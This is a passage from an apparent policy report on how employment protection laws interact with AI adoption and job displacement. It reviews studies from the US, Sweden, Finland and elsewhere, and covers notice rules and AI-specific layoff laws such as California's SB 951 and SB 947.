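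They attribute the exception to what economists call hold-up. Suppose a steelworks has spent $500 million on equipment that stands idle whenever its operators stop work. Operators who are hard to dismiss can use the threat of a stoppage to demand higher pay, so the company has a strong reason to replace them with robots. A stoppage does less damage in an office with few expensive machines. On this reasoning, strict job protection would discourage AI adoption more than encourage it in most office work.

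Fornino and Manera, whom Traverso and colleagues cite, argue that flexibility is a key advantage of workers over robots, since a firm can usually hire or dismiss a person faster than it can buy or sell a robot. AI software removes much of that advantage because a firm can often rent it by the month and cancel it when demand falls, while strict job protection laws make permanent staff harder to cut. The incentive to replace people could therefore be stronger with AI than it was with robots.

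Traverso and colleagues found these patterns only for rules that restrict dismissal in substance, not for those that only add procedure. If the same holds for AI, extra procedural requirements would do little to slow adoption.

### How dismissal costs steer innovation

The best evidence that job protection encourages automation comes from US court rulings that limited dismissal at will. In *Shielding firm value*, Bena, Ortiz-Molina and Simintzi (2022) found that higher dismissal costs led firms to develop more process innovations, which are new and cheaper ways of producing things. After a state adopted the good-faith exception, process innovation rose by 6.1% to 13.4% more than in states without it, according to UBC Sauder, the business school where Bena and Ortiz-Molina work. Rulings in neighbouring states had no effect, so a regional boom is an unlikely explanation. Something else may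 still have changed in the adopting states, a concern that also applies to Autor, Kerr and Kugler's study of the same exception.

The increase was largest where wages make up a large share of costs. When a law made workers harder to dismiss, firms that were good at innovating also raised their capital per worker more, partly by investing more and partly by employing fewer people. *Shielding Firm Value* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, reports that this allowed them to avoid a loss in market value.

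European reforms of temporary contracts provide similar evidence. *Employment Protection and the Direction of Technology Adoption* (Manera and Uccioli, 2024) compared manufacturers in 18 countries between 2000 and 2016. Five of the countries, including Germany and Italy, made temporary contracts much easier to use. Total innovation hardly changed in those five, but the share of innovative firms that introduced new products eventually rose by ten percentage points, or 15%, while the share that changed only their production methods fell by ten points, or 35%.

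If the effect also works in reverse, the unions' proposal to restrict temporary contracts while keeping permanent staff well protected would push firms towards labour-saving technology. The evidence comes from only five reforms, and process innovation includes much besides automation, such as better delivery methods. But the firms that cared most about cutting labour costs were the most likely to report process innovation.

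Job protection may also encourage innovation for a less worrying reason. Acharya and co-authors, whose work Traverso and colleagues summarise, argue that employees commit more to risky long-term projects when they are less likely to lose their jobs if the projects fail. The resulting products could create work instead of replacing it. However, Manera and Uccioli note that studies of how job protection affects radical and incremental innovation have conflicting results.

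The innovation studies and Canton can both be right. A survey of current AI use mostly shows whether firms have reorganised existing work. New production methods take years to develop, and by then many of the current workers have left. Strict job protection might therefore slow AI adoption at first and later steer firms towards the uses that need the fewest workers. No study has followed AI adoption for long enough to test this.

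### The dispute over Europe's AI investment

In its December *Economic Outlook*, the OECD (2025) calls strict employment protection a "potential key reason" why continental Europe lags the United States in high technology. The argument is that strict protection makes failed projects more expensive to close. Suppose a company starts ten risky projects with 100 staff each, all paid $60,000 a year, and nine fail. If closing a project costs half a year's pay per person, the failures cost $27 million. At 2.6 years' pay, they cost about $140 million, which the one successful project has to earn back before the company makes a profit.

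The reasoning is sound, but there is little evidence for it. The OECD cites only one source for the claim about Europe's lag, a 2024 paper by Coatanlem and Coste published by Bocconi University. In November 2025, Science|Business reported that, according to Bocconi research, job protection laws are a "first order determinant" of disruptive innovation. Canton's figures for restructuring costs also come from Coatanlem and Coste, so they don't independently confirm the claim.

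In *Regulating smarter*, Shin, Sivakumar and Westmore (2025) of the OECD also do not include dismissal law among the reform priorities they draw from the same *Economic Outlook*. They list areas such as business registration, entry to service industries, insolvency and housing, and write that deregulation "should not be the sole focus".

TUAC (2025) replied for the unions that competition between the United States and China, deep capital markets and public investment explain the pattern of AI investment. In *Employment Protection Works* (May 2026), TUAC adds that publicly funded research produced many of the technologies behind today's AI, and argues that countries with very different levels of job protection often have similarly low investment.

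That last point shows that lenient law isn't enough to create an AI industry, but strict law could still do harm, because a country may need both venture capital and the freedom to close failed projects. Still, TUAC's explanation is more convincing for the companies that develop AI. The OECD counts fewer than ten firms behind recent advances in AI. They come from five countries and are mostly American, and an industry that small depends heavily on where investors and researchers already are.

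Venture capital is a poorer explanation for why an established insurer in one country uses less AI than a similar one in another, and management may be a better one. Bick and colleagues, whom Henseke cites, attribute most of the gap in workers' AI use between the United States and Europe to differences in demographics, the mix of firms and how much employers encourage workers to use AI. That leaves less of the gap for dismissal law to explain, although the law could influence some of those differences.

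Job displacement depends more on whether companies use AI than on where it is developed. A European firm can subscribe to an American model the day it comes out, so weak AI investment in Europe gives European workers little protection.

### Displacement through rival and foreign firms

Dismissal law can slow a firm's adoption of AI only if the firm has staff to dismiss. A new insurer that handles claims with AI from the start has no claims department to restructure. In Canton's model, new technology spreads through new firms as well as established ones.

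Suppose established firms employ 1,000 people in an industry, and 100 of them leave voluntarily each year. New rivals need only 40% as many staff for the same output, and take 5% of the market in a year. The established firms then need 50 fewer people, so they dismiss nobody and hire 50 instead of 100. The rivals hire 20. Job seekers have 30 fewer openings, although no protected firm has adopted AI. If the rivals took 15% of the market, the established firms would need 150 fewer people, more than the 100 who leave voluntarily, so they would have to dismiss people or close, as some Portuguese exporters did in the 1990s.

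New firms may need many years to displace established ones, which account for most employment. US and Italian evidence on new businesses suggests that strict dismissal law also discourages people from starting firms, though it matters less to those who plan to employ very few people. Rules on who may enter a profession could slow new firms more. Shin and colleagues describe high barriers to entry for architects and accountants in France, which would protect existing practices from AI-based rivals even if dismissal were easy. Removing those barriers, as they recommend, would weaken that protection.

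Competitors that use AI may also be abroad. If a publisher in Milan buys translations from a company in Dublin that uses AI, Italian translators lose work even though no Italian firm has adopted the technology. Italian dismissal law doesn't apply to the Irish company, and the publisher hasn't dismissed anyone. Customers can also buy bookkeeping, software and telephone support from abroad.

A firm subject to job protection rules can also outsource the work, much as US employers turned to agency staff after the court rulings on dismissal. If it has outsourced its customer service, it can switch to an AI-based supplier when the contract ends without dismissing any of its own staff. A multinational can introduce AI first in a country with lenient employment law and gradually move work there.

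Dismissal law is therefore likely to delay displacement longest where customers need a local supplier and new firms find it hard to enter. Neither condition holds in software development, which is among the occupations most exposed to AI on Henseke's index.

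## Has AI reduced employment through hiring or through dismissals?

Even a very strict dismissal law will prevent little of the job loss if firms respond to AI mainly by hiring fewer people. Payroll records from several countries give some idea of whether firms have so far reduced hiring or dismissed workers.

### Young workers in the United States

Most US employers can dismiss staff cheaply, so if AI were causing many current employees to lose their jobs, layoffs should appear there early. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied monthly records from the payroll company ADP for between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. They ranked occupations by AI exposure, the share of tasks that current AI systems could do or speed up. They compared employment in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, with employment in June 2026.

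Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22–25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

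The shortfall compares employment in exposed work with employment elsewhere, so it is not a count of lost jobs. A graduate who takes a warehouse job instead of one in accounts lowers employment in exposed work and raises it elsewhere, and both changes widen the gap. Total employment of 22–25-year-olds at these firms fell by only about 2%.

Nearly all of the gap seems to come from hiring. Since 2022, hiring and separation rates have both fallen in every age group. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones, but hiring fell more in the highly exposed ones. The main sample contains only firms that operated throughout the period, so it leaves out mass dismissals from closures. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report similar patterns when they allow firms to enter and leave the sample.

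Exposure measures what AI could do in an occupation, but an exposed firm may not use AI at all. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) describes a study by Hosseini and Lichtinger that came closer to measuring actual use. The study identified US firms that had advertised for people to integrate generative AI into their work. Junior employment fell at these firms because hiring slowed, not because separations or promotions increased.

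Employers can also shut out new entrants by asking for more experience, without cutting the number of posts. Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, found that US adverts for junior software developers fell by 14–15% relative to adverts for senior ones after ChatGPT's release. There was no such fall in mechanical engineering. Most of the rise in required experience came from employers raising requirements under the same job titles. A graduate who would have qualified for a post in 2022 may no longer qualify, and dismissal law does not cover that change.

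### How to count a hire

The division between hiring and separations is less clear in US government data. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) compared workers aged 22–24 with those aged 35–44, in the most exposed fifth of industries and in all others. By this comparison, young workers' employment in the exposed industries had fallen about 16% by the end of 2025. How much of that fall came from hiring depends on how very short jobs are counted.

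Suppose a firm hires someone in January who leaves in February. A count of all hires and separations during the quarter includes both events, while a count based on who was on the payroll at the end of March includes neither. Headcount is the same either way, but the choice of count can change the explanation for a fall in headcount considerably.

| Method | Share due to hiring | Share due to separations |
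|---|---|---|
| Count every hire and separation | 19% | 81% |
| Leave out jobs that start and end in the same quarter | 62% | 38% |

The shares are of the net effect of the two flows, before adjusting for people who move between age groups, and the margins of error are wide. The second method is probably the better guide to who gets a job of any length, and by that method hiring accounts for most of the fall. But separations account for more than a third, which is higher than one would expect from the ADP data.

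Another result from Meng and Chen makes it harder to blame AI for the missing hires. In exposed industries, the number of hires per existing job held up slightly better for young workers than for older ones. Young workers still lost more because they depend more on finding new jobs. If firms normally make 60 hires a year for every 100 young employees and 20 for every 100 older ones, a 10% cut in hiring means six fewer hires in the young group and two fewer in the older group. A general hiring slowdown could therefore affect young workers more, even without AI and even if employers didn't single out young applicants.

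Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly answer this objection. They find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18–21-year-olds. In those groups, exposed and less exposed jobs differ less in how much they rely on new recruits, so a general slowdown should affect both about equally.

A similar pattern appeared long before generative AI. Meng and Chen applied the same ranking of industries to earlier periods and found relative falls of about 15% after the 2001 recession and 18% after that of 2008–09. However, older workers' employment in exposed industries fell in both earlier periods but has not clearly fallen in this one. The United States has also had no comparable recession since 2022, and the recent relative fall is well outside the normal range for three-year periods without one.

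### Sweden and the last-in-first-out rule

Swedish employers have less freedom over whom they dismiss, because they must generally make their most recent recruits redundant first. *Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) uses the monthly declarations in which employers report every salary payment to the tax authority. These records cover all employees in Sweden.

For each employer and month, the study compared employment in the most exposed quarter of occupations with employment in the rest. Lost orders or a freeze on all recruitment would affect both groups, so the comparison measures shifts between kinds of work within the same employer. By the first half of 2025, employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 5.5% relative to less exposed ones. The fall was 4.9% for ages 26–30 and almost zero for ages 41–49. Employment of people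 over 50 rose by 1.3%, but it was already rising before ChatGPT.

In a later article on the same research, Lodefalk and colleagues report that reduced hiring accounts for almost all of the fall in employment among the youngest workers. Separations in this group changed about a quarter as much as hires did.

The last-in-first-out rule can't be the main explanation for the age pattern, because it governs dismissals and most of the Swedish fall came from reduced hiring. The rule could produce a similar pattern even if AI had no special effect on junior work. If an employer has ten payroll clerks, two of whom joined last year, and needs only eight, the two newcomers, who are probably young, would be dismissed first and counted as separations. US law has no such rule, and young Americans in exposed jobs have fared at least as badly.

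The rule may still reduce hiring indirectly, because an employer that can't choose which clerks to dismiss has more reason to wait for some to leave and then not replace them. The Swedish data can't show how much of the fall in hiring this explains.

The occupation data for 2024 and 2025 are also out of date, because the register that records each worker's occupation ended in 2023 and people carry the code of an earlier job. A student who waited tables in 2023 and became a software developer in 2024 may still appear as a waiter. Lodefalk and colleagues argue that such errors make the measured effect smaller. This one would make it larger, because the software company would appear to employ one fewer young person in exposed work, and the difference would look like a missing hire.

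The timing adds to the doubt, because the gap for 22–25-year-olds was close to zero throughout 2023 and opened in early 2024, just after the occupation codes stopped being updated. Over the same period, the share of workers with no code rose from about 10% to 20%. Only 13% of the young people who entered the data in 2023 were in the most exposed occupations, which limits the possible error but doesn't remove it. The published margin of error, from 4.9% to 5.8%, doesn't include this possible error, so the Swedish figure is less certain than that range suggests.

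### Interest rates, remote work and education

Central banks raised interest rates sharply in 2022, and firms recruit less when borrowing is expensive. In most countries, this effect is hard to separate from that of ChatGPT, which arrived a few months later. Sweden's central bank first raised rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, and Lodefalk and colleagues used that gap to test the two explanations on 4.6 million job adverts. Adverts for occupations exposed to AI should have started to fall behind others in April if interest rates were responsible, but only after November if AI was.

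Lodefalk and colleagues compared the fall in job adverts after the interest rate increase with the fall after ChatGPT. This is a good test, but it doesn't give a firm answer for adverts because the result depends on how AI exposure is measured. With one measure, adverts for exposed occupations fell by about 12% relative to others after the rate increase and by a further 6% or so after ChatGPT, though the second fall could be chance, which suggests that interest rates explain the drop better than AI does. With a different measure, the result reversed, with a fall of about 2% after the rate increase and 9% after ChatGPT.

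Interest rates are a less convincing explanation for the fall in young people's employment. The gap inside Swedish employers stayed small through 2023, when rates peaked, and widened most from 2024, although the central bank began cutting rates in May 2024. Higher rates can affect hiring with a delay, and the missing occupation codes also date from 2024, so the Swedish timing is supporting evidence at best. In the United States, the gap was still widening in mid-2026, long after rates had peaked.

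Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested several rival explanations. The next table shows how far employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind their employment in the least exposed fifth, after allowing for other differences between the occupations.

| Difference allowed for | Gap by June 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
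| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of graduates | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points, not statistically significant |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap, but adjusting for education halves it. The figures fit two explanations. Employers may have cut back on graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that a degree provides, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect that the researchers want to measure.

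Lambert and Schindler think remote work is a bigger factor than this table implies. Junior staff need supervision and learn from the people around them, so they are worth less to an employer whose experienced staff work from home. The occupations suited to remote work are largely the ones exposed to AI. Using data on 243 million hires in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, they found that each factor alone predicts a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. The comparison is between occupations two standard deviations apart, which for remote work is roughly the gap between construction carpenters and financial analysts. When they included both factors, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI mostly disappeared.

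The two US results are hard to reconcile, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work in the table above. The results may differ partly because one study tracks the number of young people in work up to mid-2026, while the other tracks the junior share of new hires up to 2025. An employer that cuts junior and senior hiring by the same proportion would leave that share unchanged.

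Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, mainly have it do tasks for them. Their employment showed no similar pattern in occupations where users mainly have Claude help with their own work. This difference suggests that AI contributed to the fall, since neither remote work nor interest rates should produce it. Meng and Chen found a difference in the same direction in government survey data, but their estimate was too imprecise to be strong evidence.

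In all of these accounts, employment fell because employers hired fewer people. But if remote work or interest rates caused part of the drop in hiring, that part isn't displacement by AI.

### Finland, Denmark and European firms

In Finland, young people's employment in exposed occupations has not fallen and, if anything, has risen slightly. Kauhanen and Rouvinen, whose work Lodefalk and colleagues discuss, found this using records for the whole population and the same within-firm comparison as the early US research.

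Lodefalk and colleagues checked whether Finland's different mix of jobs explains why its results differ from Sweden's. They reweighted their Swedish data to match Finnish industries and occupations and used the Finnish study's measure of exposure, but the Swedish fall barely changed. Low use of AI doesn't seem to explain the difference either, since Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues report in *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area* that more than 80% of Finnish firms use AI, one of the highest shares in the euro area. Finnish vocational training may explain it by leading more young people into jobs that AI affects less. The Swedish occupation codes are another possible reason.

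Denmark, where employers can dismiss individuals fairly easily, also shows little effect. Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use to official employment records and found almost no change in earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. According to Meng and Chen, a later version of the study found no decline in early careers linked to a workplace's adoption of AI. The study is valuable because it measures actual use, but two years may be too short for employers to have reorganised their work.

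The United Kingdom looks more like the United States. Klein Teeselink found that firms highly exposed to AI reduced employment, mostly in junior positions and by hiring less. In France, where dismissal law is much stricter, Palladino and co-authors found fewer hires and fewer terminations on permanent contracts among young workers in exposed jobs, according to Meng and Chen.

*Across the Atlantic*, by Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues, applies one method to large firms in the United States and the European Union, using online career profiles up to October 2025. After removing changes that affected a whole firm, it finds that early-career employment in jobs exposed to AI fell by similar amounts in both places. Online profiles are less reliable than payroll records, and an EU average combines countries with very different laws. Still, the similarity suggests that differences in dates and methods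 partly explain why the headline figure is much larger for the United States than for Sweden.

Two economists at the European Central Bank, Lebastard and Sondermann (2026), found in a survey of about 5,000 euro-area firms that those using AI were no more or less likely to add or cut jobs than those that didn't use it, after allowing for differences in size, industry, profits and sales. Heavy users were about 4% more likely to take on staff. This result came from small firms, and AI made no difference to employment at large ones. A European Investment Bank study found something similar.

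Ferrando and colleagues also find no sign of overall job losses, but they use the same survey, so this is not independent confirmation. Only 7% of firms described their AI use as significant. Expanding firms may also be more willing to try AI, in which case growth would lead to AI use rather than result from it. A firm that hires three experienced engineers and no graduates would also appear in this survey as a growing employer.

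### Signs of rising dismissals

Separations can fall even when dismissals rise, because they also include resignations. Suppose 25 of a firm's 100 young employees resign in one year and the firm dismisses five. The next year, other employers are hiring less, so only 18 resign, and the firm dismisses ten. Separations fall from 30 to 28 although dismissals have doubled. Falling separation rates in exposed US occupations therefore make a large increase in dismissals unlikely, but they don't rule out a moderate one.

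Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite one study, by Hyman and co-authors, that found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among graduates in AI-exposed jobs in California. The evidence comes from a single state with an unusually large technology industry, but it deserves attention because AI companies and their early customers are concentrated there.

There is a similar hint in Europe, where Lebastard and Sondermann found that firms using AI to reduce labour costs hired less and laid off more people than other firms. Only 15% of firms using AI named labour costs as a reason for using it, too few to affect the overall result. In an ifo Institute survey that Lebastard and Sondermann cite, many German companies expected AI to lead to some job cuts within five years. US employers also blame more of their announced job cuts on AI than they did in 2025, though such announcements are weak evidence.

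### Strict and lenient law compared

AI has reduced employment mainly through lower hiring in the United States and the United Kingdom, where job protection is weak, and also in Sweden. AI can therefore affect job seekers more than employees even without strict dismissal law. This weakens a common argument against job protection, that young people would still be able to find work if firms could dismiss staff freely. It is also less likely that protection could have prevented much of the job loss so far, since most of it didn't involve dismissals.

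US employers have mostly not needed dismissals, partly because employment has fallen slowly. Young people's employment in exposed US occupations fell by 11% in a little over three and a half years, or about 3% a year. A firm where 10% of staff quit each year could shrink about three times as fast simply by not replacing them. It is therefore unclear how many workers US employers would dismiss if they needed to.

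The comparison can't show whether strict law makes the loss to young people larger. Results differ between neighbouring Sweden and Finland but are similar in the United States and the European Union as a whole. With so few countries, an apparent effect of dismissal law could easily come from differences in training, in how firms use AI or in the data. If firms reorganise around AI more slowly under strict law, that could also hide a tendency for the law to put more of the burden on new recruits.

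Comparisons within the United States avoid some of these problems. Meng and Chen found a relative fall of about 20% in young people's employment in parts of the economy where union membership was above the median, compared with 15% where it was below. Union agreements often protect long-serving staff, so this difference is consistent with protection for insiders shifting losses to outsiders. But median membership was only 4.9%, and many workplaces in the upper group have no union. The results were also almost identical in states with and without right-to-work laws, which weaken unions by banning compulsory fees. Meng and Chen treat the union result as descriptive, not as evidence that unions caused the difference.

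Dismissal law would matter most if AI removed work faster than people left voluntarily, but none of these studies covers such a period. In such a period, the figure to watch would be separations among experienced workers in exposed occupations, because they resign less often and have the most protection to lose.

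## Notice periods, disclosure rules and limits on AI layoffs

Notice laws set a minimum time between the day workers learn they will lose their jobs and the day their pay stops. Notice gives workers time more directly than any other part of employment protection, and several of the new US rules on AI build on it. Most of those rules require employers to explain a dismissal but still allow it.

### Longer notice in Sweden

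Swedish law requires one month's notice for people with less than two years' service, rising to six months after ten years. Many collective agreements for office staff in private firms add another six months for people over 55 with ten years' service. In *Mandatory notice and layoff, job search, and efficiency*, Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues (2024) used this age rule to study the effects of longer notice on office staff aged 52 to 58 who received notice between 2005 and 2016. People just under and just over 55 have similar prospects, so a sudden difference in outcomes at 55 probably comes from the rule.

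| Outcome | Effect of being just over 55 |
|---|---|
| Length of notice | 2.6 months longer, from 6.7 |
| Time in the old job | 1.3 months longer |
| Time out of work over two years | Shorter by nearly as much |
| Time until a new job starts | No measurable change |
| Pay in the first new job | About 3% higher |
| Earnings in the next calendar year | 11% higher |

Notice grew by less than six months because some workers over 55 did not qualify and others took severance pay instead, which Swedish employers may offer if the worker agrees. Severance rose by about half a month's pay at the threshold.

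More generous unemployment benefit usually delays the next job, but longer notice did not, because people looked for work while they still had a job. About 10% of employees normally search actively, but about 30% did after receiving notice. For the same amount of searching, people in work were 12% to 29% more likely to find a job than unemployed people. On average, people just under 55 took a pay cut of 9.3% in their first new job, compared with 6.1% for those just over 55. Most of the gain in pay went to people who moved straight from one job to the next.

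Longer notice made the first year easier, but the gain in pay had disappeared after two years, partly because people with shorter notice kept moving to better jobs. By then, both groups earned about a quarter less than before they lost their jobs.

Cederlöf and colleagues also separated the effect of notice from that of severance. Workers under 55 tended to get larger payments when many of the colleagues leaving with them were over 55, presumably because unions negotiated for the whole group. An extra month of notice reduced time out of work by 0.6 months and raised pay in the next job by 1.7%. An extra month's salary in severance lengthened time out of work by 1.5 months and did not improve pay. The severance result applies to people who chose money over notice, who may have been in less of a hurry to work. An earlier study Cederlöf and colleagues cite found that two months' severance delayed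 the next job by only ten days.

### What notice costs

Cederlöf and colleagues estimate that a worker's output falls by about a third during notice, based on a comparison of firms that made cuts of similar size but had to give different lengths of notice. Longer notice also keeps some people in jobs that are no longer worth doing when they could have started new ones. The next table compares these costs with the gains, in months of the worker's pay.

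| Effect of the longer notice | Months of pay |
|---|---|
| More time in work and better-paid jobs | +1.16 |
| Lower output during notice | −0.49 |
| Staying too long in the old job | −0.38 |
| Net effect on production | +0.29 |

The evidence shows that longer notice helps workers, but it is unclear whether it raises total production, because the margin of error runs from about −0.4 to +1.0. Cederlöf and colleagues also don't account for hiring, which would fall if employers couldn't recover the cost of longer notice through lower wages.

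For AI, the amount of output lost depends on when the employer gives notice. If it waits until the system is running, the worker may have almost nothing left to do, and the loss will be much more than a third. If it knows in January that the system will start in July, it can give notice in January and lose much less. In that case, though, the law only makes the employer tell its staff earlier, which is useful to them but doesn't slow the introduction of AI.

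The benefit might also be smaller if AI reduces hiring across a whole occupation, because starting a job search early would then help less, unless people used the time to prepare for different work.

### How many weeks workers get

| Rule | Approximate notice |
|---|---|
| Swedish law, under two years' service | 4 weeks |
| OECD average, four years' service | 6 weeks |
| US federal and Californian law, large layoffs only | 9 weeks |
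| New York and New Jersey, large layoffs only | 13 weeks |
| Swedish law, ten years' service | 26 weeks |
| Swedish agreements, over 55 with ten years' service | 52 weeks |

Retraining takes about nine and a half months per person in the US records that Levy Yeyati used, even with no wait for a place. The 60 days' notice that US federal law requires would cover about a fifth of that. That is enough time to apply for jobs people can already do, but not to learn a new occupation.

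Many US workers don't get even 60 days' notice. According to *Duration Dependence and Heterogeneity* (2023), which uses US data on notice and unemployment, the federal WARN Act applies only to employers with at least 100 full-time staff, and only when they close a site or unit and cut 50 or more jobs, or make a mass layoff. A mass layoff means laying off 500 people within 30 days, or at least 50 if they make up a third of the workforce. Workers would get notice if AI eliminated a whole claims department of 60 people, but federal law may not require any if it removed 150 of a firm's 600 jobs across many departments.

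An employer that breaks the federal notice rule can owe each worker up to 60 days' back pay, according to *SB 951* (2026), an analysis by the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement. For someone on $60,000 a year, the maximum is just under $10,000. A firm in a hurry could choose to pay this and dismiss people immediately.

### Rules that mention AI

Some newer rules apply specifically to AI. They differ in whether they delay a dismissal, make it more expensive, forbid it or only require the employer to disclose the reason for it.

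| Rule | Status | Effect on a dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 951 | Signed September 2026 | Reveals the cause, with no extra delay |
| New York, layoff notices | In force since 2025 | Reveals the cause |
| Connecticut, Public Act 26-15 | In force since October 2026 | Reveals the cause |
| US Congress, Warner–Hawley bill | Proposed | Would reveal the cause |
| California, SB 947 | Applies from July 2027 | Forbids dismissal by software alone |
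| China, Hangzhou ruling | Decided on appeal | Rejects AI as a lawful reason |

California already required 60 days' notice when a site with 75 or more staff lays off at least 50 people within 30 days. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), an employer must now say in that notice if AI or other automation caused the layoff "in whole or in substantial part". The notice must carry the heading "This notice is for a technology displacement" and give the number, occupation and location of the jobs, the tasks that will be automated and the type of system that will do them. The state will publish summaries every quarter. The law doesn't change who is covered, the 60-day notice period or the penalties, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, a law firm's briefing.

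The first proposals went much further. CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), a record of the bill's versions, describes an early one that would have required 90 days' notice whenever automation displaced 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less. Larger employers would also have had to give displaced workers the first chance to apply for other posts, and couldn't have dismissed them during the notice period without good cause. That version would have covered the 100-person firm that dismisses 30 people because of AI, which the law that passed doesn't cover because its threshold is 50.

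Lawmakers first cut the 90 days to 60 and later dropped the separate notice rule. If the Swedish results held in California, another 30 days of notice would have shortened each worker's time out of work by about two and a half weeks. This estimate is rough at best, because the Swedes in the study were older office staff who already had much longer notice.

The more important provision dropped from the bill, which appeared in several versions, required employers to tell the state when they permanently stopped recruiting for an occupation because of AI, with a penalty of up to $500 a day for failing to do so. It would have addressed reduced hiring, which is how AI seems to have lowered employment so far, more directly than any other US rule described here. The signed law instead calls for a report on AI and hiring from the state's employment department by January 2028. The department may include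 recommendations for a notice rule, but a summary of existing research would also satisfy the law.

SB 951 sets no effective date, and California laws of this kind normally take effect on 1 January of the following year. Giella says it takes effect in July 2027, but that date appears in the text of SB 947, the separate law on dismissals by software.

### Whether employers will tell the truth

A disclosure rule works only if employers report honestly, and in New York no employer cited AI in the first year. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer interviewed by Giella, attributes this to a lack of guidance about what counts as an AI layoff and whether employers must answer. California asks for more detail, so a false notice would be harder to write. But the employer still decides whether AI was a "substantial" cause, which the law doesn't define. A firm that dismisses 80 people after a fall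 in sales and then buys AI software instead of rehiring them could honestly cite either the fall in sales or AI.

Disclosure could still be useful. Colleges and job centres could use a quarterly list of occupations and tasks to see which workers to expect, and researchers would have better evidence than the reasons employers give in press releases. It would also be cheap, since the employment department estimated that even a broader version would cost $1.8 million to set up and at least $400,000 a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 951* (2026). However, the data would cover only large layoffs, so a firm could stay off the list by shrinking gradually and not replacing workers who leave.

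Connecticut similarly requires layoff notices to address whether the cuts are connected to AI or other technological change. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025. Under the bill, the Department of Labor would collect figures from companies and federal agencies on the layoffs they link to AI, and publish the totals. Members of both parties introduced a version in the House in June 2026. One of them, Sara Jacobs, says it would also provide data on changes in hiring and on retraining. If so, the public would learn more from it than from any of the state laws, but it would not delay any layoffs.

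### Dismissals decided by software

California's other law, SB 947, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). If an employer relies mainly on one, a person must check the result against other evidence, such as a manager's evaluation or the employee's own work. The employer can't use the result if the evidence doesn't support it. The employee must get a written notice and can ask what data about them the system used. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, say no other US state bans relying solely on automated systems for these decisions.

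SB 947 protects workers against careless or unfair selection for layoffs, but not against losing their work to AI. Suppose an insurer wants to cut 100 of its 500 claims handlers and uses software to rank them. From July 2027, someone must check each case before the insurer acts on the ranking. But the law does not apply if the directors decide to close the whole department because AI can handle the claims, since people made that decision.

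The penalty is $500 per violation, and officials can also sue for damages and legal fees. Once it is clear that an employer used such a system, it has to prove that it followed the rules or didn't mainly rely on the system. This burden of proof may be a stronger incentive than the penalty, because the employer will need records of each human check. A union can waive the law in a collective agreement that offers its own protection from management by algorithm.

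The politics of the two bills suggest that stronger limits would be hard to pass even in California. The state's union federation sponsored both bills and the Chamber of Commerce opposed them, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier version of SB 947 in 2025. Union leaders then warned that his record on eight AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president, but he signed only some of the eight (Johnson, *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded*, 2026).

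### Is replacement by AI a lawful reason?

TechTarget's *Bans on AI layoffs* explains that Chinese law allows layoffs when a business faces circumstances beyond its control, but an appeal court in Hangzhou, in eastern China, has ruled that adopting AI is not one of them. A labour arbitration panel in Beijing had taken the same view in a case that the city published in December 2025, in which a company had automated the work of a man who collected map data. The reasoning is that a company chooses to adopt AI, so the consequences are not beyond its control.

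The same facts lead to different results elsewhere.

| Country | Is AI replacement a valid reason? | What the employer must do | What it remains free to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Most employers need no reason | Give notice of large layoffs | Dismiss at once in smaller ones |
| United Kingdom | Yes, as redundancy | Consult, select fairly, consider other posts | Dismiss if no suitable post exists |
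| Germany | Yes, as an operational reason | Look for other posts, select by social criteria, hear the works council | Decide for itself whether to automate |
| China, on the Hangzhou view | No | Agree changes with the worker, or pay | Let contracts expire, stop hiring |

The Hangzhou ruling probably makes AI layoffs more expensive rather than preventing them. Employers in China normally owe one month's pay per year of service for a lawful layoff and twice that for an unlawful one, though a worker laid off unlawfully can ask for the job back instead. For someone on $60,000 with six years' service, the cost would rise from $30,000 to $60,000. In the earlier calculation, that would lengthen the delay from 1.6 to 3.4 months if the cost of AI halves every year, or from 11 months to nearly two years if it falls by 10% a year.

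TechTarget calls the ruling the most significant precedent so far, but Chinese courts are not bound by the decisions of another city's court. TechTarget also expects employers to get round such rules by giving other reasons for dismissals, cutting pay or moving people to worse jobs.

### Consultation and works councils

European employers usually have to discuss large layoffs before they make them. In the United Kingdom, consultation must start at least 30 days before the first dismissal if an employer plans 20 to 99 redundancies at a site, and 45 days before if it plans 100 or more. Since April 2026, a tribunal can award each worker up to 180 days' pay if the employer fails to consult, twice the previous maximum. This penalty can be much larger than the wages an employer would save by skipping a 45-day consultation.

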